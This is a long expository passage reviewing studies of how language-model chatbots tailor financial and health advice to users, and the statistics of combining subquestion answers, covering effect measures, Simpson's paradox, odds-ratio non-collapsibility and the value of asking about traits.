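A factor can also have a low weight even when it is vital to a few people. Suppose a chatbot puts 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent in stocks depending on risk tolerance, except that 1 client in 100 needs the money at once and gets no stocks. The exception would account for only about 7 percent of the variation in stock allocations. But rarity can't explain the low weight the models gave to timelines, because about a quarter of the invented clients had a timeline of five years or less. A model that kept all of them out of stocks would have given the timeline a large weight.

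### Advice without a correct answer

Nobody can say exactly how much the woman should hold in stocks. Advisers disagree, and the best portfolio depends on disputed assumptions about future returns. Ross and Lo argue that they don't need to know the right answer, because any sensible rule for choosing a portfolio would depend on more than one of the client's traits. They therefore test whether the advice changes with the client's details, not whether it is accurate.

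According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance when they tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles, but considered it broadly appropriate. The simplest version of modern portfolio theory supports this view, because in it the only thing about a client that affects how much to hold in stocks is how strongly she dislikes risk.

Ross and Lo reply that what people say about their tolerance for risk is a poor guide to it. People overstate it when markets are rising and understate it after losses, and they often answer the same question differently the next time. Ross and Lo also note that legal standards require advisers to consider a client's capacity to bear losses as well as their willingness to take risks. Capacity seems decisive in this woman's case, because she will need the money in three years however she feels about risk.

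Their test can show that a language model neglects her timeline, but a model that used it could still advise her badly, for example by recommending more stocks to people who need their money soon. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) uses a more definite standard, comparing language models' advice with a life cycle model, which calculates how much people should spend and hold in stocks at each age. The life cycle model gives a correct answer only for people who accept its assumptions.

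If a client says nothing about risk, the advice she gets will depend partly on which chatbot she asks. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama's answers were cautious by default, Gemini's reflected a moderate appetite for risk, and GPT's were moderately aggressive and varied the most. All three models' answers changed when the researchers assigned them an investor's age group or wealth bracket, but by different amounts. These traits may have little effect on the advice once the client has also stated a risk tolerance.

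The woman can run a small version of the test herself by asking again in a new conversation and changing only the three years to thirty. If the percentage in stocks stays about the same, the chatbot isn't using her timeline. She would need to ask each version several times, because answers also vary by chance.

### More products, less tailoring

Financial chatbots will probably search the web, so Ross and Lo repeated the test and required the models to search. When searching was optional, the model they tried almost never did it. All four models spread the money over more products when they had to search. GPT-4o's portfolios had been as diversified as about five equal holdings, and became as diversified as about eight.

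The effect on the use of traits varied by asset and model. In GPT-4o, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82 to 42 percent for cash but only from 88 to 81 percent for stocks. In GPT-5.4 Mini, the weight of risk tolerance for stocks rose by 9 percentage points.

Searching also made clients' portfolios more alike for the three GPT-5.4 models. To measure the similarity of two portfolios, Ross and Lo add up the smaller of the two percentages for each product, add up the larger ones, and divide the first total by the second. If one client has 60 percent in a stock fund and 40 percent in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, the similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. With searching, the average similarity between clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and stayed at 0.26 for GPT-4o.

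By that measure, GPT-4o tailored its advice the most, although it also relied the most on a single trait. One possible reason is that the list contained near-duplicates, such as an S&P 500 fund and a total stock market fund. If one client gets the first and another gets the second, their portfolios count as different even though the risks are almost the same. Some of the apparent tailoring may be arbitrary.

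The models' explanations also don't reliably show whether the models used what the client told them. Ross and Lo had two other language models compare explanations written with and without web search. The judging models rated GPT-5.4 Nano's explanations with search as better tailored to the client in 87 percent of comparisons, even though searching had made its portfolios more alike. A chatbot can mention the woman's retirement date in its explanation without having used it to choose the portfolio.

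### The same answer for different people

When a client gives no details, a chatbot can only offer the same advice it would give everyone. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined how safe such advice is for different people. They wrote 48 questions about money and health, based on Reddit posts but without personal details, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in finance or health care invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and little support from family or friends.

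A judge then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for an unspecified user and then for the person in a profile. A 5 means safe and a 3 means somewhat unsafe. The table shows results averaged across the three chatbots.

| Information about the user | Money | Health |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Profile with low vulnerability | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Profile with medium vulnerability | 4.6 | 4.2 |
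| Profile with high vulnerability | 3.0 | 2.9 |

In one case, a 17-year-old girl recovering from anorexia asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating less and weighing oneself regularly, which is ordinary advice for most people who ask but could cause her to relapse. It mentioned a history of disordered eating only in its last line.

Their financial case is less convincing. A delivery driver with two children earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. One step in the answer is to put the money in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues object that his cards charge over 20 percent interest and the account would pay about 4 percent, so leaving the debt unpaid for a year would cost him at least $560. But the next step is to pay off high-interest debt, so he would get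 the advice he needed if he read that far.

The judge was a language model, OpenAI's o3, and the researchers did not check its ratings against human experts' ratings. Its instructions also allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability, which could explain up to about half of the two-point drop. It is still plausible that generic advice suits people with serious problems less well than others, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

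A study of another kind of personalized tool gives further reason for caution about such judges. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a system that summarizes scientific papers to suit a particular researcher. Language models rated its output highly. In interviews, 21 users were also satisfied with most of it, but they found nine kinds of flaw that the models had missed. Language models asked to predict the users' ratings did no better than always guessing the most common rating.

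### Would it help to say more?

People who ask for advice usually mention something about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues also tested questions that contained personal details. For each topic, 100 chatbot users ranked 14 details, such as income, age and health, by how likely they were to mention them. Ten professionals ranked the same details by how much they mattered for safe advice. The researchers then added the top one, three or five details from each ranking to the questions.

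With five details disclosed, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. Kempermann and colleagues call the effect of disclosure minimal, which seems to understate it for questions about money. On those questions, the five details that professionals ranked highest shrank the average gap from 1.8 points to 0.8. On health questions, the gap for Claude Sonnet 4 shrank only from 2.2 points to 1.4.

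The details users said they would mention helped about as much as the ones professionals chose, because the two lists were similar. On average, the lists shared 4.5 of their top five details for health topics and 3.75 for financial ones. For questions about debt, users would have mentioned their job and age, while professionals wanted to know about family and health.

The experiment doesn't show why a gap remained. The chatbots may have needed some of the other nine details, or they may have failed to use the five they had. Giving them the full profile would have helped separate these explanations.

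*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to doing so, because it gave 18 models the decisive fact about each user. Its benchmark has 157 user profiles, each with a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,507 requests that would be harmless from most people but dangerous from that user. One is an order for beer from someone who is pregnant. On average, the models refused only 18.6 percent of these requests, so they often failed to use the information they were given. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8 percent, but it also refused about 30 percent of requests from users for whom they were harmless. All 18 models are now old.

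Some of the benchmark's own labels are based on a group's record, as if it were a fact about one person. In and colleagues expect a model to refuse when someone with a conviction for arson asks how to start a fire quickly. People with such convictions may well be more likely than others to misuse the answer, but this person might want to light a campfire.

### Asking before advising

A chatbot could also ask for the details it needs. Ross and Lo cite a study in which Takayanagi and colleagues found that language models were as good as humans at drawing out investors' preferences, but that problems arose when the models got those preferences wrong. The answer to the delivery driver asked about his debts and likely expenses only at the end, after a complete plan, when he might reasonably have stopped reading. A model that asks first also has to choose which details are worth asking for, and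 the rules for splitting questions address that problem.

Asking clients more questions can't fix every problem that Ross and Lo found. The 61-year-old woman had already told the chatbot when she would need her money. If it asked her again, she would give the same answer, and it might still base the portfolio on her stated risk tolerance.

The client may not be able to tell whether the chatbot used what she told it, either. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had a summary of a long survey about the person's life for one group, summaries of their earlier conversations for another, and neither for a third. People's views of how useful and competent the chatbot was depended more on how long they had been using it than on whether it had any information about them. The study didn't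 measure whether the advice was good, but it suggests that clients' satisfaction is weak evidence that advice is tailored to them.

### When personal details make the answer worse

More information about a person can also lead a model to make mistakes. In the tests by Balepur and colleagues, the system suggested ways to adapt each report. A language model checked GPT-4.1's suggestions and judged that 6.5 percent contradicted the user's question when they were based on the question alone, compared with 15.9 percent when they were also based on a profile of the user. Some profiles also described all of a researcher's work in terms that were true of only a few papers.

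A financial chatbot with a long memory could make the same mistake. If the woman called herself an aggressive investor at 45, when she had twenty years to recover from a crash, the chatbot might still treat her as one at 61. Personal details can also weaken other safeguards. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that models with memories of a user's ordinary life were more likely to comply with harmful requests.

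### Advice for a client or for a group

Regulators' suitability rules allow an adviser to recommend an investment only if it fits the client's circumstances. Ross and Lo say the American standard covers risk tolerance, age, income, timeline and the need for ready cash, and that it also applies to automated advisers. A chatbot that put the woman's savings mostly in stocks because she called herself aggressive would probably fail this standard, even if the same portfolio suited many other clients.

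The UK has added a service called targeted support, which is less closely tailored to each person. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, describes it as suggestions "designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics." According to *Targeted support*, a summary by the law firm CMS, a company defines in advance the groups and the situations in which it will make a suggestion. Everyone in the same group and situation then gets the same ready-made recommendation.

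The FCA made the final rules in February 2026, and its *PS25/22* (2025) set 6 April as their start date. Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026) reports that 13 firms had applied for permission by July, up from seven in March. Barclays received permission in September. The savings app Plum followed in October and plans to deliver its suggestions through AI, according to Professional Adviser's *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market* (2026).

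Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025) quotes the main test, which is that a firm needs reasonable grounds to think its support "would achieve a better position for the client" than no support. This test is less demanding than suitability because it compares the suggestion with doing nothing instead of with advice that fits the client. Targeted support could still do a lot of good if most people would otherwise get no advice.

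The test is about the individual client, but the firm mainly knows which group the client belongs to. Suppose it defines a group of people aged 55 to 65 with more than £20,000 in cash, and suggests that they move half of it into a stock fund. Of 100 people who do so, 80 don't need the money for years and end up £1,500 better off on average. The other 20 need it soon and end up £2,000 worse off. The average gain across all 100 is £800. The firm could avoid these losses by putting people who need their money soon in a separate group, but, as with age in the drug trial, it would first have to suspect that the difference mattered.

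A chatbot that chooses portfolios mainly by risk tolerance resembles targeted support, because it comes close to giving four ready-made suggestions to four groups of clients. But targeted support defines its groups in writing, so a regulator or critic can check whether the definitions are incomplete. The chatbot presents its suggestions as personal advice, and Ross and Lo had to use 1,000 invented clients to find the groups.

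From June 2027, British firms will also have clearer rules for an option in between, called limited scope advice. The FCA published the final rules in December 2026 in *PS26/27*. Under the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*, the recommendation must still suit the individual client, but the firm has to consider only information relevant to that advice. It also doesn't have to use a detailed questionnaire to assess the client's attitude to risk.

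This makes advice cheaper to give, but the firm now has to judge which facts are relevant. The retirement date of a British client in the woman's position is plainly relevant, and an adviser who never asked for it would struggle to defend a portfolio of stocks. Other omissions would be easier to excuse. For example, a firm that advises only on her savings might not ask about her health, although an illness could force her to stop working and start spending the money next year.

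## Which ways of splitting the question keep the answer valid

A firm that considers only the relevant facts about a client first has to work out which facts are relevant. An advisor who splits a question between workers has to do this for every subquestion, because a fact can be relevant to only some subquestions.

Suppose the asker is a 65-year-old man thinking about a drug that prevents strokes. One worker looks up r, the share of people who would have a stroke within ten years without the drug. Another looks up d, the share of those strokes that the drug prevents. If x stands for everything the advisor knows about the man, the number he needs is the average benefit among people like him,

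b(x) = r(x) × d(x).

This equation is true by definition, since d(x) is the drop in risk among people with traits x, divided by their risk without the drug. The advisor then subtracts the harms, weighted by how much the man minds them. If the workers' figures are accurate, the combined answer is right when five conditions hold:

1. Every trait of the asker that is known to change an answer reaches each worker whose answer it changes.
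2. All the answers hold for the same group.
3. Nobody multiplies averages of quantities that vary together.
4. The measure of the effect suits the way the advisor combines the answers.
5. Answers about taking the drug or going without it describe what would happen if people like him did so, not what happened to those who chose to.

The list follows from the equation and isn't a published theorem. Most of the items have published counterparts, but those mainly concern decisions for whole populations.

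### Telling only one worker

Suppose half of the people the man's age have diabetes. Their risk of a stroke is 30 percent, and the drug prevents 10 percent of their strokes. The other half have a risk of 10 percent, and the drug prevents 50 percent of their strokes. The man doesn't have diabetes. Assume that a worker who doesn't know this gives the average of the two halves. The table shows what the advisor would calculate, depending on which workers know.

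| Who knows he has no diabetes | Risk without the drug | Share of strokes prevented | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither worker | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| Only the worker asked about risk | 10% | 30% | 3 points |
| Only the worker asked about the drug | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
| Both workers | 10% | 50% | 5 points |

The right answer is 5 points. Telling neither worker gives 6 points, and telling only one gives 3 or 10, which are both further off.

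The second row resembles the usual shortcut for statins, which combines a personal risk with a trial's average effect. The shortcut is correct if the drug prevents the same share of events whatever the patient's traits, because then only the first worker needs to know those traits. Huitfeldt and colleagues give a general formula for whole populations, which multiplies each group's risk by its risk ratio (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) and averages the results over the groups. It is enough to split the population by the traits that change the ratio. A single asker belongs to one group, so no averaging is needed.

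This also determines which traits each subquestion has to include. If a trait raises the risk of stroke but doesn't change the share of strokes the drug prevents, only the first worker needs it. A trait that changes neither, perhaps the man's job, can stay out of both questions. If nobody has studied how a trait changes the drug's effect, the second worker can only give the figure for a wider group and say so.

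### Multiplying averages

The 6 points in the first row aren't even the average benefit for the whole group. The drug spares 3 in 100 people with diabetes a stroke and 5 in 100 people without it, so the average is 4. Multiplying the averages overstates the benefit because the people at highest risk respond least to the drug. In general,

E[r × d] = E[r] × E[d] + Cov(r, d),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Here it is −2 points, and 6 − 2 = 4. If risk and response were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the averages would give the right figure for the group.

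The mistake depends on where the 30 percent came from. It is the plain average of 10 and 50. A trial of the whole group would instead find that the risk fell from 20 to 16 percent, a reduction of one fifth. That figure gives more weight to people with diabetes, who have 15 of every 20 strokes:

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%.

A worker might report either the trial's overall result or an average of two subgroup results as "the average reduction," but the advisor can safely multiply only the overall result by the group's risk.

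The correct average of 4 points suits a health system that plans to treat everyone. It also suits a man who has never been tested for diabetes, if half of such men have it. The advisor can find this average by working out the complete answer for each possibility, 3 and 5 points, and averaging only at the end.

Jansen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, recommend the same order for health systems deciding whether to pay for a drug. In their example of an invented cancer drug, running each simulated patient's own traits through the whole model and averaging last gave a gain of 0.275 years of life in full health per patient. Combining the whole population's progression rate with the drug's effect on a patient with average traits gave 0.414, which is 50 percent too high. Combining the progression rate of a patient with average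 traits with the drug's effect across the whole population gave a gain that was 44 percent too low.

These errors occurred even though both inputs described the right population. When Jansen and colleagues took both inputs from a younger, healthier trial population, the estimates were two to three and a half times the correct gain.

### Kidney stones of two sizes

Two workers can also answer correctly about different groups without anyone noticing. In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986), open surgery got rid of kidney stones in 78 percent of patients, while percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which a surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 83 percent. If a different worker looks up each treatment, the asker will choose nephrolithotomy. The results look different when patients are grouped by stone size.

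| | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better with both small and large stones, but worse overall. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happened because large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of the open surgery patients had them, compared with less than a quarter of the other patients.

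An asker who knows the size of her stone should compare the figures in that row. If she doesn't know it, she needs overall figures based on the same mix of sizes. *Causal Confirmation Measures* gets these by weighting each treatment's results by the share of all 700 patients with each size. The success rates are then about 83 percent for open surgery and 78 percent for the puncture, almost exactly the reverse of the original figures. (All these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and surgery has changed since 1986, so they aren't a reason to choose open surgery now.)

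The second condition allows the workers to use different studies. The estimate of the stroke drug's effect can come from a trial in another country, if it is reasonable to assume that the drug prevents the same share of strokes in people with the man's traits in both countries. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the transport assumptions discussed with the Los Angeles trial.

### An odds ratio that changes when groups combine

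Many studies report an effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a risk of 50 percent means odds of 1 and a risk of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is the odds with treatment divided by the odds without it.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Campbell and Jansen (2026) imagine a treatment that prevents lung disease and has the same odds ratio in smokers and non-smokers. The risks with treatment and the benefits below follow from their figures.

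| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Benefit | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 50% | 38% | 12 points | 0.61 |
| Non-smokers | 12% | 8% | 4 points | 0.61 |
| Half of each | 31% | 23% | 8 points | 0.65 |

The treatment has the same odds ratio in both halves, but the odds ratio for the mixed group is closer to 1. The group's risk is the average of the two risks, but its odds are not the average of the two odds, because odds rise faster than risk. Without treatment, the odds are 1 in smokers and 0.14 in non-smokers, which average 0.57, but the group's risk of 31 percent gives odds of 0.45. Statisticians call a measure with this problem non-collapsible. The benefit in percentage points doesn't have it, since the group's benefit of 8 points is the average of 12 and 4.

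If a worker reports the mixed group's odds ratio of 0.65 and the advisor applies it to a smoker, the estimated benefit is about 10.5 percentage points instead of 12. Campbell and Jansen suspect that such errors are usually small compared with the statistical noise in a typical study. Mistaking an odds ratio for a risk ratio can cause a larger error. An advisor who multiplied the smoker's 50 percent risk by an odds ratio of 0.61 would promise a benefit of nearly 20 points.

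*A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) lists how to combine each measure with a baseline risk r. The risk with treatment is

r + D for a risk difference D,

R × r for a risk ratio R,

O × r/(1 − r + O × r) for an odds ratio O.

A worker who reports an effect therefore has to report which measure it is.

### Which measure stays the same?

The choice of measure matters most when the asker's baseline risk is far from the trial's. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses data on drugs for high blood pressure. Over five years, the drugs multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6, both in people whose risk was 1.5 percent and in people whose risk was 20 percent. The benefit was 0.6 percentage points in the first group, 8 in the second and 4.5 overall. Subtracting the overall benefit from the first group's risk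 would give an impossible risk of minus 3 percent.

The risk ratio transferred better from one group to another in this case, but it can also fail. Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette as a model of a harmful treatment. One round with one bullet in six chambers multiplies anyone's chance of survival by five sixths. For someone who otherwise has a 10 percent risk of death, the risk rises to 25 percent, a risk ratio of 2.5. Applying that ratio to someone with a 50 percent risk gives an impossible 125 percent. The survival ratio is five sixths for both people and gives the correct risk for the second, 58 percent.

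*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) generalizes from models like this. If a treatment lowers risk by switching off the outcome in some people, and those people are equally common in groups with different baseline risks, the risk ratio is stable across the groups. If a treatment raises risk by switching the outcome on, the survival ratio is stable under the same condition. An advisor might therefore need one measure for a statin's benefit and another for its side effects.

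Others prefer a single measure. Colnet and colleagues find that the risk difference is generally the easiest to move between populations, because researchers need to adjust only for traits that change the difference, not every trait that affects the outcome. They accept that this doesn't always work for yes-or-no outcomes such as strokes, and the minus 3 percent is an example. Campbell and Jansen report that Doi and colleagues argue for the odds ratio, because a constant odds ratio never produces an impossible probability at any baseline risk, while a constant risk ratio above 1 can.

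That argument shows only that a constant odds ratio is possible. In *Controversy and Debate*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues found that odds ratios tended to vary with baseline risk across 40,243 meta-analyses. In a later reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), they call the reasoning of Doi and colleagues circular because it assumes a model in which the odds ratio is constant. For relative measures in general, researchers detected that the effect varied with baseline risk in 12 to 25 percent of 27,692 meta-analyses, depending on the method, though they would have missed some variation in the rest because of small studies.

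The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events happen with and without treatment, has the same problem as the odds ratio. In simulations, *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) found that risk ratios held in a new population once the researchers accounted for differences in the effect, but hazard ratios still might not hold if the populations differed in strong causes of the outcome.

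No single measure seems likely to be right for every treatment, because which one is stable depends on how the treatment works. An advisor can still check whether the choice of measure affects the decision. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) uses a trial of lung screening in which CT scans lowered the six-year risk from 6.8 to 6.3 percent, a difference of 0.53 percentage points and a ratio of 0.92. In a target population with a risk of 15 percent, the benefit would be 1.23 points if the ratio stayed the same and 0.53 points if the difference did. Someone from that population who would accept the scans for a benefit of half a point can decide without knowing which measure is stable, but someone who wants a full point can't.

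### What happens to people who act

An advisor can meet the first four conditions and still be wrong. Suppose both workers know that the man has no diabetes. The first looks up men without diabetes who weren't taking the stroke drug and finds that only 6 percent had a stroke, because doctors had already prescribed the drug to the men they were worried about. The first worker halves that figure and estimates that the drug would lower the man's risk by 3 percentage points, when it would actually lower it by 5.

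The kidney stone figures may also have this problem, even within each size of stone. Weighting by size removes the bias only if surgeons' choices depended on nothing else that affects success. If they also tended to send frail patients for the puncture, the comparison would still unfairly favor open surgery. Weisenthal stresses that nobody can tell from the data alone whether such a factor is missing.

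Weisenthal also discusses a version of this problem in language models, which learn largely by imitating text. A model that imitates medical notes learns which treatments doctors tend to choose. If all the doctors in some community prescribed statins by cholesterol level alone, the model would learn to do the same, regardless of whether patients had heart attacks. Its answer to "What should a man like this take?" could therefore describe doctors' habits correctly but give no information about what the drug would do for him.

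### Four ways to share the traits

Advisors can pass the man's traits to workers in several ways. No experiment seems to have directly compared the four below, so the judgments rest on the arithmetic above and how each split works.

| Split | Answer for the man without diabetes | Privacy | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traits passed | 6 points | Workers learn nothing about him | Each figure is easy to look up, but the looking up won't reveal that it doesn't apply to him |
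| Traits added only at the end | 3 points if the advisor corrects only the risk | Only the advisor sees his traits | The correction may have no source |
| Traits passed throughout | 5 points | Each worker sees only what that subquestion needs | Each question names its group, so a mismatch is easy to see |
| Shared profile that workers can open | 5 points if both use his diabetes status, 3 or 10 if only one does | Every worker can see everything | Requires a record of what each worker opened and used |

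Passing the person's traits along at every step is the best default, but whoever splits the question has to know which traits matter. If the workers share a profile of the man, one who reads the stroke trial and sees that diabetes matters can look up whether he has it. But another worker may not look, and the experiments on decomposition and on financial advice suggest that models often ignore details they have.

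A shared profile also exposes the most personal information. Konigorski and colleagues describe a tension between personal advice, which needs a lot of data, and privacy, which requires sharing as little as possible. Removing the man's name may not be enough, since genetic data and patterns of behavior can identify him on their own. Giving each worker only a few traits reduces the risk, but not by much if one company runs all the workers and stores every question.

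Adding the traits at the end can work well if the workers return tables instead of averages. The first worker would answer "30 percent with diabetes, 10 percent without," and the second "10 percent with diabetes, 50 percent without." The advisor then picks the right entry from each and gets 5 points. Neither worker learns whether the man has diabetes, but both must divide people by the same traits. This method suits one or two traits but soon becomes impractical with more, because five yes-or-no traits make 32 groups, most of which no study has measured well.

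Workers could also name any trait that would change their answer, however the advisor splits the question. In the example of the 70-year-old woman, the worker who found the trial could have added that the effect differs by age, and the advisor would then have known to ask for a second figure.

### Which trait to ask about

An advisor often doesn't know a trait that could matter and has to decide whether to ask. A question is worth asking if the answer could change the choice by enough to justify the trouble. Decision analysts have long measured this as the value of information. When the choice is between taking a drug and not taking it, the value of asking about a trait is

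V = Σ P(z) × max(b(z), 0) − max(b, 0).

Here P(z) is the probability that the asker gives answer z, b(z) is the average benefit minus harms among people who give that answer, and b is the same average for everyone. The zeros stand for not taking the drug. The sum is the expected result if the advisor asks first, and the last term is the expected result without asking.

Suppose the advisor in the 70-year-old woman's case doesn't know her age. Without asking, the advisor recommends the drug, for an average gain of 6 points. Asking lets the advisor recommend it only to patients under 60, who make up three quarters of the total, which raises the average gain across all patients to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0, or 7.5 points. The question therefore adds 1.5 points. The table compares it with two others, also using invented figures.

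| Question | Benefit by answer | Does the advice change? | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you over 60? | No (75%): +10. Yes (25%): −6 | Yes | 1.5 points |
| Are you a woman or a man? | Woman (50%): +8. Man (50%): +4 | No | 0 |
| Are you allergic to this kind of drug? | No (99.5%): +6.4. Yes (0.5%): −80 | Yes | 0.4 points |

Asking about sex has no value here because both men and women should take the drug, even though it helps women twice as much as it helps men. The allergy is still worth asking about, although it affects only one person in 200. If finding out someone's age required a test as unpleasant as losing 2 points of recovery, the advisor should skip the test and recommend the drug.

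The value of each question depends on what the asker wants. If they dislike the side effects as much as losing 5 points, the net benefit is 3 points for women and −1 for men, and asking the person's sex is now worth half a point. So it makes sense to ask about preferences before deciding which medical questions to ask.

Considering questions one at a time can miss two that are useful only together. Suppose that the drug lowers recovery by 6 points in men over 60 and raises it by 10 in everyone else, and that the four combinations of age and sex are equally common. Men gain 2 points on average, and so do people over 60, so neither question alone would change the advice to take the drug. Asking both would identify the men over 60, and advising them not to take it would raise average recovery across the whole population by 1.5 points.

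The rule also depends on good estimates of b(z). If an advisor took the aspirin trial's results by star sign at face value, the rule would favor asking everyone's birthday. The advisor first needs to move the subgroup estimates toward the overall average, as in the blood pressure example, and the rule would then give star signs no value. The rule can't give a value to a trait that nobody suspects is relevant, although workers can help by naming more of the traits that matter.

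### How much does a good decision need?

Konigorski and colleagues propose three stricter conditions for AI models. They warn that if none holds, a model's recommendation isn't guaranteed to be the best and may be harmful.

The stroke drug fails the first two conditions, which require a treatment to work for everyone, either always or in a situation the model can recognize. Of 100 men without diabetes, 10 would have a stroke within ten years if untreated, and 5 would if they took the drug. The drug makes no difference to most of them, and nobody can identify the men whose strokes it would prevent. A man should still take it if he minds the side effects less than a 5-percentage-point higher risk of stroke, because a good decision requires only the best guess of the drug's effect on him, not certainty. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) calls the average effect among people with someone's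 traits the "best guess" for that person's own effect, in the sense that it has the smallest average squared error.

The third is closer to the five conditions for a valid split, but it requires the model to give the best treatment for every patient, and the man needs an answer only for people with his traits. If his choice is easy, even the five conditions are more than he needs, because they guarantee the right number and he only needs to know whether the benefit is above or below the smallest he would accept. The first table had answers of 3, 5, 6 and 10 points. If he would take the drug for a benefit of 2 points, all four lead to the right decision. If he wants at least 4, the answer of 3 points would lead him to refuse a drug he should take.

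The conditions set by Konigorski and colleagues are too weak in one respect, because they don't mention what the patient wants. A treatment that works for everyone isn't necessarily the best choice, since another may work better or have side effects that the patient minds less.

They also point out that a treatment's effect can change over time, and that there is little or no data on rare diseases. The five conditions don't solve either problem. If a drug works less well after two years, the advisor needs to know its benefit over the whole time the man plans to take it. And if nobody has studied a disease, splitting the question into four will give the advisor four guesses, which may look more reliable in a table than a single guess.
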